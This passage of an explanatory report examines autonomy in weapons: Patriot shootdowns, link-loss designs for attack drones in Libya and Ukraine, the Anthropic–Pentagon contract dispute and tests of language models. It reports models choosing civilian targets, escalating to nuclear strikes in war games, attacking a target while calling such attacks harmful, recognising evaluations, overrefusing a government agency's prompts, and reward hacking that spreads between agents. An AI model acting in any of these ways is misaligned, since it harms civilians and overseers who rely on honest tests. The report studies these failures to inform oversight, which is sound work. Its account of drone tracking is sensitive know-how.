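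Hawley reports that the Army added more checks before a launch and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But as of 2017 it had not lengthened training substantially, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events didn't follow the script.

### More human control or better automation

The Defense Science Board concluded that operators should have more control over the Patriot, which would require new software, displays and training. Hawley agrees that crews trusted it too much, but doubts that people can reliably supervise such a system. He thinks an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is effectively fully automated, even if the rules require human control. He favours longer training on difficult cases, so that crews learn when to distrust the system.

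The strictest kind of human control can make an air defence system too slow to be useful. Hawley writes that after a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the decision in effect took the Patriot out of the fight, though luckily no more missiles came.

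CNA instead lists the F/A-18 shootdown among its examples of fallible human judgement, because the operator did not look at information that would have identified the jet. It also describes mistakes that involved little automation. In March 2003, American attack aircraft killed at least ten US Marines at Nasiriyah after a controller told the pilots that no friendly forces were north of a bridge. Friendly fire caused 17 per cent of American casualties in that phase of the war. CNA therefore wants states to compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong target, rather than assume that a human decision is safer. It does not propose removing people, but argues that they do more good earlier, for instance in planning, than in the seconds before a shot.

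A third explanation focuses more on the people who buy and design the software. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of four cases in a theory of how flawed acquisition and development contribute to military accidents. Another case is the destroyer USS John McCain's collision with a tanker in 2017. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. The Gettysburg case fits this explanation fairly well, because the fault was fleet-wide.

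In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for human judgement although his own had failed. As an officer in Afghanistan in 2009, he authorised fire that wounded two of his own soldiers, after radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gunners had all led him to the same conclusion. He thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped, but that a person should still make the decision. His argument is mainly about ground combat, and he accepts that autonomous weapons may work in "structured airspace". The Patriot cases weaken that concession, because crews shot down two aircraft even though the airspace over Iraq had published routes.

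Human approval seems to help only if the person has different information from the machine and enough time to use it. In the earlier example, with nine real alarms and four false ones, an operator who agrees with every classification prevents no errors, while one who rejects half of the false alarms and 5 per cent of the real ones saves two aircraft and lets through about half a missile on average. That is probably a good trade-off if the missiles carry conventional warheads, but perhaps a terrible one if they carry chemical weapons, as commanders feared in 2003.

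Better automation could also have saved White by matching the Patriot's track with the E-3's. It would have helped the Tornado less, because the battery that shot it down had no good link to the wider network. The comparison CNA asks for is still missing. The Patriots' two shootdowns in 41,000 flights give a rough error rate for crews with automation, but there is no comparable figure for crews without it facing the same missiles in the same crowded airspace.

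## Drones that choose targets after the radio link is lost: Libya and Ukraine

Unlike the Patriot crews, who had a screen and could hold fire, the operator of a small attack drone can lose contact with it in mid-flight because the enemy jams its radio or it drops behind a hill. Its makers therefore have to decide beforehand what it will do if that happens. People most often cite Libya in 2020 as the case of a drone attacking on its own, but the evidence for it is weak. The evidence from Ukraine is newer and better, though most of it comes from one side.

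### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a four-rotor drone, made by the Turkish company STM, that dives at its target and explodes. An operator can steer it, or it can steer itself with a camera and image-recognition software. It became famous through a March 2021 report by the United Nations Panel of Experts on Libya. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the passage, which concerns an offensive by the UN-backed government against the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar in March 2020. The panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating troops and supply convoys. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

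The panel did not say that robots might have hunted people on their own for the first time, although several publications read its account that way. The "or" in its account leaves open which weapons hit the convoys, and the sentence about connectivity describes what the drones could do, not what they did in any particular attack. A Verge article, which Rešlová also reprints, says that Haftar's forces suffered "significant casualties" as a result, but the panel used those words for Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, pointed out that missiles and howitzers were also in use, which makes it even harder to attribute deaths to one drone.

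The panel also gathered its evidence mostly from a distance because of the war and the pandemic. According to the French site Theatrum Belli, the panel relied on testimony and social media, but probably no one could establish that the drones were fully autonomous without intercepting their radio signals.

STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the drones had attacked autonomously and stressed the role of "a manual operator pressing a button", according to EurAsian Times. Turkish military sources told Gürcan (2021) that Kargu-2s had been used in Libya several times, but that the drones flew themselves only as far as the target area, where operators decided whether to strike. The sources were anonymous and had an obvious interest in saying so. But their account is compatible with almost everything the panel wrote, since nobody disputes that the drone has a mode for attacking without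 a link. The dispute is about which mode was used. A witness on the ground could not have told, because, as the analyst Zachary Kallenborn put it, a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually".

### How a drone finishes an attack without its operator

Most AI-equipped attack drones in Ukraine use software for a narrower task called terminal guidance, steering the drone over the last stretch to a target that a person has already chosen. The operator watches the drone's video and marks a vehicle on the screen. The onboard software saves that patch of the image and looks for the area that most resembles it in each new frame. It then measures how far this area is from where it should be in the picture and steers to reduce that distance. The vehicle's size and angle in the picture change as the drone approaches, so the software keeps updating the patch. The tracking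 and steering don't need a radio link, so the drone can complete the attack if jamming cuts the link after the target is marked.

LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) describes the Bumblebee, a drone from Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, whose software helps to pick out a particular target, lock on to it and guide the drone to the hit, with or without a pilot and under jamming. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* cites an operator of the Lancet, another exploding drone, used by Russia, who can switch on a feature called "Ira" that "takes over and does the job". Ukrainian specialists whom CSIS consulted were more sceptical about one widely reported Lancet strike on a fast-moving sea drone, because the flight path in the video looked to them like human steering.

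Tracking a target is much easier than recognising one. Suppose the drone's camera has a picture 1,280 pixels wide and a field of view of 60 degrees. A truck six metres long covers about 7 pixels at 1,000 metres and about 67 at 100 metres. If jamming begins at 1,000 metres, the operator has approved a blurred shape, perhaps with help from a reconnaissance drone, and loses the picture before the view becomes clear. The software can follow the shape without identifying it. It can also switch to another object by mistake, for example when smoke hides the truck and a similar shape stands next to it.

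### What happens to the operator's veto

Designers have three main choices for a drone that loses its link.

| Design | What the operator has approved | Can the operator still stop the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Abort | nothing, unless the link holds | no need: the drone breaks off |
| Continue to the marked target | one particular object | no |
| Search an area for a new target | a place, a period and a kind of object | no, and the operator never sees the target |

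If a drone aborts its attack when it loses the radio link, the lack of a signal counts as a refusal, as it does with the firing circuit that stays disconnected until an approval arrives. This fully preserves the operator's veto, but it also lets the enemy stop every attack by jamming the link.

With the second design, the approval still applies after the link fails, but nobody can withdraw it. At 30 metres per second, a drone needs about 33 seconds to cover the last 1,000 metres, which is long enough for a civilian car to pull up beside the truck. Designers can reduce this risk by letting the drone continue only if the link fails in, say, the last ten seconds of flight. The American directive would still class such a drone as semi-autonomous, because a person selected the target.

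A drone that searches for a new target is an autonomous weapon under the same definition. The operator gave only general permission before launch and can no longer veto a specific attack. In Hamilton's story, the drone stopped the operator's refusals from reaching it by destroying a radio tower. Here the enemy's jammer blocks them, even if the drone has no incentive to disobey.

### Evidence from Ukraine

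Neither army appears to have published how many of its drones select their own targets, or how often those drones pick the wrong one. CSIS reports that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, and that drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. But CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukrainian systems typically don't find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves.

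The best-documented exception is a Russian strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. According to Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, operators had programmed a Molniya, a cheap drone resembling a model aeroplane, to fly to a particular petrol station and choose its exact target there by itself, most likely propane tanks. It crashed into a wall instead, and the explosion killed a 19-year-old student and two men.

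Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains why Ukrainian investigators think the drone was autonomous. The Molniyas in these attacks carried cameras but no antennas, and the group of about six that included the fatal drone gave off no radio signals. Investigators also found small Nvidia computers inside. A drone that flew to a stored location by matching its camera picture to a map could have all these features too. The stronger evidence is the data on the computer, which the Russians had not encrypted and which Ukrainian officials say included code showing which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack. Reporters saw the wreckage of two other Molniyas and photographed the computers, and Nvidia confirmed the model. Outsiders still depend on Ukrainian officials and the experts who worked with them to know what the code contained.

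If their account is right, the drone was heading for the kind of object its makers had trained it to attack and had not misidentified it, so better recognition would not have helped the people at the petrol station. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the station. Local officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming these drones at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks.

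It is unclear how common such drones are. Three days before the strike, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported mass use, but Ukrainian officials later said Russia had been testing them there since May. CSIS, which belongs to neither side, judges that Russia has "likely" fielded another fully autonomous drone, the V2U. This judgment rests largely on Ukrainian examinations of intercepted V2Us, which lacked the parts an operator would need to control them. CSIS also reports civilian casualties from the V2U, but its researcher Kateryna Bondar told Kramer that the July strike would be the first documented case of a Russian drone of this type killing civilians. The earlier casualties may have been injuries, or deaths that nobody documented well enough.

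The boldest claim on the Ukrainian side comes from a drone manufacturer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who said that ten quadcopters attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut in 2024 with no connection to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, as quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. Operators then flew other drones into the area and found that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). The three known hits also don't establish a reliable hit rate, because the later flights could have missed anyone whom other soldiers had carried away.

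Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his post as Ukraine's defence minister, told Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, that Ukraine had tested a drone that picks targets without a radio link, using it in strikes on occupied Crimea, but had not mass-produced it. UNITED24 Media, which has state backing, reports that the defence ministry's current rules forbid fully autonomous operation and require a human to verify targets. It isn't clear how the Crimean tests fit those rules. Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* (2026) reports that in October 2026 military officials still said that people decide whether to use lethal force, while developers warned that autonomous weapons were getting closer.

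The highest success rate in these accounts, "as high as 95%", comes from a photo caption in UNITED24 Media and refers to AI-assisted interceptors, which attack other drones in the air. A drone against the sky is much easier to recognise than an enemy truck among other trucks on a road, so the figure shows little about drones that select targets on the ground.

### Smoke, decoys and shared tanks

Conditions at the front in Ukraine constantly differ from the data used to train targeting software, a problem called distribution shift. Smoke and branches can hide any vehicle, and nets and welded metal cages change its outline, so software trained on clean photographs may miss it. Decoys cause the opposite error, in which the software mistakes painted wood for a tank. The attacker usually loses only a drone, but people near the decoy could be hurt.

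Captured and similar vehicles are a harder problem. Both armies use tanks of the same Soviet designs, and each has captured vehicles from the other, so software can identify a tank's model correctly and still be wrong about which side it belongs to. An operator often works out the side from context, such as which position the tank drove out of. A drone that arrives alone and has the tank in view for three seconds lacks that context.

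Some of the training also takes place in simulation. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the Zaporizhzhia drone was "trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Such training is cheap, but the drone may encounter things in battle that the simulator left out.

Armies can respond by retraining the recognition software. CSIS describes Mushtra-E, a Russian system that collects images from an army's own drones, retrains the software on them and sends the updated version back to the aircraft. This should help with new camouflage after the first encounters, until the enemy changes it again. As with the X-62A agents, each retraining also makes earlier tests weaker evidence of how the software will perform.

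### Limits on area, time and target type

If nobody can stop the drone after launch, limits set beforehand have to replace the operator's control. In a 2021 statement that Rešlová reprints, the ICRC called for new binding rules limiting where and for how long autonomous weapons may operate and what they may attack. It also wanted to prohibit any use of them against people.

The time limit is the easiest to enforce, because a clock needs no outside signal. To enforce an area limit, the drone needs its position, and jamming often blocks satellite navigation along with the radio. The Zaporizhzhia drones navigated by stored images of the terrain, which works until snow or shelling changes it. A limit on target type depends entirely on the drone's target recognition.

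Attacking some types of target poses much less risk to civilians than attacking others. The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the 1980s, can circle for up to nine hours and attacks air-defence radars. Kallenborn notes that a child walking down the street won't have a high-powered radar in a backpack. A drone that uses image recognition, however, might mistake the child for a soldier.

A smaller area does not necessarily make each attack less likely to be wrong. Suppose an area contains 300 civilian vehicles and 3 enemy ones, and the software recognises every enemy vehicle but mistakes 1 per cent of the civilian ones for enemies. It will find three real targets and, on average, three false ones, so about half of the attacks will be wrong. If the army halves the area and both kinds of vehicle are spread evenly, there are half as many of each and the share of wrong attacks stays about the same. If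 it chooses an evacuated stretch of road with 3 civilian vehicles and 3 enemy ones, the share falls to about 1 per cent. The choice of place therefore matters more than its size. That choice is difficult in Ukraine, where the front has changed from two lines of trenches to what Kramer describes as overlapping zones, more than 18 miles wide, in which either army can kill anyone who moves.

According to Kokhanovskyy, the Bakhmut drones had no useful limit on target type, so the choice of area was the only protection, and a wounded or surrendering soldier inside that area would have had none. The Zaporizhzhia drone was apparently limited to a single petrol station and a narrow class of objects, but it still killed three civilians. Tight limits can keep a drone close to what its commander chose, but they can't make that choice lawful or help the drone avoid a wall.

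### Why the record disappears

When a pilot flies an exploding drone by radio, someone can save the video it sends back. A drone without a radio link sends nothing back, and the explosion usually destroys its computer. Small Wars Journal points out that such an attack may leave no operator logs or video, which makes it harder to check whether the attack was lawful or who was responsible.

Investigators in Zaporizhzhia were lucky that some Molniya drones failed to explode and that their data was not encrypted. But drones that fail to explode may differ from those that complete an attack. Even an intact computer may show only which objects the drone could attack. To explain why it chose one target, investigators would need the camera images from when it made that choice and the scores the software gave each object in view.

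An army could fit the drone with a tough memory unit, like an aircraft's flight recorder, but it would add weight and cost, and the enemy would usually be the one to find it. A short radio message before impact might work, unless jamming blocks it. The cheapest remedy is to keep a copy of what was loaded onto the drone before launch, including the software version, the area, the time limit and the list of targets. This would show what the commander had allowed, but not why the drone attacked a particular truck.

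### The case for autonomy under jamming, and the objection

CSIS calls the radio link a "tether" and the shared weakness of today's drones. When jamming, terrain or distance cuts it, most drones fall or drift off course. A strike with a single remotely piloted drone can also take three to six people, and drone pilots have become prime targets. Fedorov sees this as a reason to remove soldiers from the front. He says "robots and drones should be doing the fighting wherever possible" because that is how Ukraine keeps its soldiers alive. Ukraine is fighting a larger army that is testing the same technology. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports President Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027.

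Some supporters even argue that weapons should be required to have AI. Kramer reports them as saying that an artillery shell falls on whatever is there, while a drone with a camera can at least check before it strikes. This argument is good if the drone replaces a shell that the army would have fired at the same place, but much weaker if the drone lets the army attack places it would otherwise have left alone.

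Opponents object on principle as well as on safety grounds. Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice chair of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, calls autonomous target selection "a moral line that should not be crossed" in *Ukranian Drones*. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop is an illusion anyway, because operators are under pressure to defer to the machine. The Patriot cases support his claim for systems in which an operator confirms what the software proposes. His claim applies less to terminal guidance, where the operator usually finds and marks the target before the software takes over.

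The practical objection to a drone that starts selecting targets when the link fails is that it loses human control just when its training is least likely to match what it sees. Jamming means that an enemy is nearby, active and prepared, and probably using decoys and camouflage. If jamming affects only the last kilometre, terminal guidance to a target the operator has already chosen gives an army most of the benefit without this risk. The military case for letting the drone search for its own targets is strongest where jamming covers the whole route and no operator ever gets a picture, but there the army also knows least about what the drone will find.

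## Language models in military systems: the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Language models take instructions in words, unlike the small image-recognition programs that the drones in Ukraine use to choose targets. American forces already use language models for intelligence analysis and planning. In 2026 the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, the AI company Anthropic, disagreed over whether a supplier may forbid the use of its model in autonomous weapons. The court papers are a good source on who controls a language model once it runs on a classified network.

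### The refusal and the blacklisting

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the history, most of which neither side disputes. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, since 2024, and Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed more than those for ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

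In autumn 2025 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

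Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Claude was reportedly still running in the Pentagon's Maven targeting system when the war with Iran began a day later. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, who was negotiating with Amodei for the Pentagon, nevertheless sent him new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

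### Anthropic's case

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave different reasons for the two refusals. He objected to mass surveillance mainly on principle. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei argued that the law has not caught up with this.

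Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Amodei wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that the best models at the time were not reliable enough to power them and the necessary guardrails did not yet exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability, but the department had not accepted. Amodei did not object to partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine.

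The statement describes fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans "out of the loop entirely". A drone that selects its own targets while a supervisor watches and can stop it is autonomous under the Pentagon's directive, but it is unclear whether Anthropic's terms would have forbidden it.

Amodei also accepted that the department, not a company, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. He said Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that Claude was essential to it.

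### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". On this view, the law and elected leaders decide how the country fights, and a supplier that adds its own limits, even wise ones, is making military policy without answering to voters. According to the German broadcaster DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

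If that is true, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the military little. But switching a weapon on also counts as human involvement, so Parnell's statement does not rule out weapons that choose their own targets after launch, which are the ones in dispute.

The department's other main argument concerned its dependence on Anthropic. In a memorandum, Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation, and that the model was a black box that might contain hidden biases. He later said Anthropic's leaders had stated in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, it is the Pentagon's best point, because an officer under attack can't wait for a supplier's approval. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the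 America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, makes a similar argument. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical software keeping control over lawful uses.

Michael also argued that the department could no longer trust Anthropic, because the company had taken the dispute to the press and had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The second complaint was weak, because it rested on a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to another contractor, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

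### Two courts disagree

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that Hegseth had designated it under two different laws, so it sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. The law at issue in her court covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or subvert a system. Lin held that the law is aimed at covert acts and that openly insisting on a contract term is not covert. By then the government had largely dropped the claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model and argued instead that it did not trust the company.

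Lin also found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. The two limits had been in place for two years, and the department had granted the company a top-secret clearance during that time. Officials first raised a supply chain risk after the dispute became public. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, notes that the department can still lawfully choose another supplier under the ruling.

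The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, decided the case under the other law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that in April the court refused to suspend that designation, citing the active military conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in Anthropic were reason enough to exclude it. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority wrote of the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

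The difference between the two laws explains only part of this disagreement. Lin had accepted Anthropic's claim that the Pentagon retaliated against it for its views, but the D.C. Circuit rejected that claim. A company's refusal to sign a contract is hard to separate from its public explanation of that refusal, and the courts weighed them differently.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its main argument, as summarised in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, is that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.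 At the start of December 2026, the designation challenged in Washington still stands and keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. Lin's ruling blocks the other designation, as well as Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It published some of the wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The department may use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The clause therefore forbids only what other rules already forbid. If the department relaxes its policy, OpenAI's limit relaxes too, whereas Anthropic's would have stayed in place until both sides agreed to change it.

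OpenAI argued that its other protections were stronger than the clause. Its models would run only in the cloud, not on the weapons, it would keep control of its safety filters, and staff with security clearances would stay involved. Amodei dismissed this "safety layer" as "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information, a technology news site, published in March.

Amodei's criticism seems too harsh on the cloud requirement. A model in a distant data centre can't choose targets for a drone that has lost its radio link, which is when armies most want the drone to choose for itself. The criticism fits the filters better. A filter checks only the text going in and out, and a request to rank twelve vehicles for attack looks the same whether an officer will study the list or a drone will fire at the first entry.

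Other suppliers also accepted the Pentagon's standard. Axios reported in February 2026 that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had agreed to "all lawful use" on classified systems. In April, The Information reported that Google had agreed to "any lawful government purpose". The contract reportedly says Google's models should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no veto over lawful operations and requires the company to help adjust safety settings when the government asks.

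### Contract terms, training and instructions

A supplier or an army can set rules for a language model in three places: the contract, the training and the prompt, which is the text the model receives when someone uses it. The table compares them for Claude on a classified network, based mainly on evidence before the district court that the government did not rebut.

| | Contract term | Trained behaviour | Instruction in the prompt |
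|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see it | both parties | nobody directly, though both can test for it | the Pentagon and its contractors, but not Anthropic |
| Who can change it | both parties together | Anthropic, by training a new model that the Pentagon then has to accept | whoever writes the prompt, at any time |
| What enforces it | the courts, or ending the contract | the model's learned tendencies | the model's learned tendency to follow instructions |

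Anthropic has no access to the model after delivery, so it cannot read the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't intervene. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare was therefore a promise with no technical enforcement. If an officer had broken it, Anthropic would probably have learned of the breach from the press or a whistle-blower, if at all. This weakens Hegseth's charge that the company held a veto, but the contract term also gave the public little protection.

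The Pentagon's concern is stronger when it comes to training. The government argued in court that, whatever the contract allowed, Anthropic could secretly change the model's behaviour in advance to match its own moral views. There is no evidence that it has done so, but trained limits have got in the way of a government user. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, was using an ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the model's training led it to refuse some of the agency's prompts, which a contract term could not have done. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nobody suggested that it was deliberate.

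Lin answered that the department tests every new model before using it, and that many software suppliers could hide unwanted functions. Her second point is more convincing because it applies equally to OpenAI and Google. The first depends on how much the tests can find, and they could easily miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances, such as an order to strike a particular kind of building.

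Instructions in the prompt are the easiest kind of rule to change. An officer could type "propose no target within 500 metres of a hospital" and change the distance a few hours later. If the prompt authorises a strike that the model's training discourages, the outcome depends on how strong each influence is.

None of the three can block a weapon from firing, as a lock on the firing circuit would. If the department wants a weapon to wait for approval whatever a language model outputs, it has to build such a lock outside the model.

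### Tests on the law of war and in war games

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how language models choose targets. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 acted as decision-makers in 90 simulated crises, each lasting several turns, in three regions. All three models chose civilian targets, which the principle of distinction forbids, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. Llama chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 0.90, so an army's choice of model could greatly affect how often civilians are targeted.

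The models also tolerated more harm as a crisis went on. Drinkall's measure of expected civilian casualties averaged 16.5 in early turns and 27.7 in late ones. Testing a model on one decision at a time would not reveal this increase.

These models are now well behind the best, and newer ones may do better. They were also general-purpose products that no army had adapted for targeting. On the other hand, the simulation gave them information in writing, whereas a model that directs real weapons may have to work out from poor images whether a building is a school, so it could break the rule by mistake.

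In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 war games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model surrendered. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit but escalated sharply when it had a deadline.

Payne's game allowed nuclear strikes, so it tested the models' judgement more than their obedience. Its result doesn't show that they would ignore an order not to launch such strikes. The effect of the deadline is more relevant to autonomous weapons, because it means that a model can look cautious in testing and act differently under time pressure, which is normal in war.

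Tests that only ask a model about the rules are even weaker. "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident" (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) examined a model that had attacked a target in a cybersecurity test. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate, though the model often called such attacks harmful when asked separately. A model could therefore pass even a hard exam on the law of war and still break that law when it has a task to finish.

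This evidence comes from computer tasks and may not fully apply to weapons. A model's training may discourage attacking a computer system much more than proposing an air strike, or the reverse. But in both cases, breaking the rule can be the quickest way to complete the task.

### When the model suspects a test

According to the district court, the Pentagon and its contractors check a new Claude model by giving it prompts that imitate real use and comparing its behaviour with earlier results and with human answers.

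Such tests are less informative if the model recognises them. "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor" (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

Suppose a similar model completes 1,000 trials of a rule about protected buildings without breaking it. By the 3/n rule given earlier, this supports a failure rate below 0.3 per cent. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of the trials, only 40 show how it behaves when it does not, and these support a bound of only about 7 per cent. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000 when the model does not suspect a test, engineers would need 30,000 such trials, or about 750,000 in total if it suspected a test equally often.

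This is the worst case, in which suspicion changes the model's behaviour so much that the other 960 trials are no guide to real use. A model can consider that it might be in a test and still act as it would have otherwise. The copies of OpenAI's o3 broke or kept their promises depending on what they believed the grader wanted, which shows that such beliefs can affect behaviour, but not how much they affect it in Mythos 5.2.

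Tests can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that infers it is in a simulation may take risks with people it classifies as fictional. The same inference would be dangerous in a real war. A report of a missile attack on a city resembles thousands of invented scenarios, so a model might treat a real order as an exercise.

More realistic tests would help, and the Pentagon is better placed than its suppliers to build them. Anthropic can't read the prompts that Pentagon staff have sent to Claude Gov, but the Pentagon can, and it could use them to build tests that differ from real work in as few details as possible. A trial period in real operations, with the model only proposing targets, would also give the model much less evidence that it was being tested, though the trials would accumulate slowly.

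### Rule-breaking that spreads between agents

Armies may use many models together, for instance one to analyse images, another to propose targets and others to check the proposals. Models that carry out tasks with little supervision are called agents. Testing each agent alone would miss any effects the agents have on one another.

Sumer Vaid measured that effect in 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents ("Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms", November 2026). Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94 per cent cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. The cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

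An effect of this size would undermine the usual argument for using several checks. Suppose three agents compare each proposed strike with the rules of engagement, and a forbidden strike goes ahead only if all three approve it. If each agent wrongly approves 2 per cent of forbidden strikes, independently of the others, all three approve about one forbidden strike in 125,000. If a wrong approval by the first agent instead raises the rate for each of the other two to 44 per cent, all three approve about one in 260.

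The rates for strikes could be quite different, since Vaid's agents were cheating at tasks and no one was in danger. An agent that cheats gets credit for work it has not done, whereas a checker usually gains nothing by approving a bad strike. The cases would be more alike if the army judged its agents by how many targets they process, because every agent would then have a reason to let doubtful strikes through and would see others getting away with it.

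Hiding the checkers' answers from one another should prevent much of the copying. Using models from different companies might also help, though they may behave similarly because developers train them on similar text. Vaid found that rejecting a cheat gave little protection against its spread, so an officer who rejects a forbidden strike may also need to restart the agents that saw the proposal.

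## The US directive on autonomy in weapon systems

The main Defense Department policy behind the human-control clause in OpenAI's contract is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The January 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles, a flow chart and a working group, but Breaking Defense (2023) found no major new limits in it. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the revision, told the publication that it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon system.

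### Operator intent as a requirement

The directive's central rule is that a weapon must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. A commander can exercise judgment by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target, and then launch a weapon that selects the individual targets.

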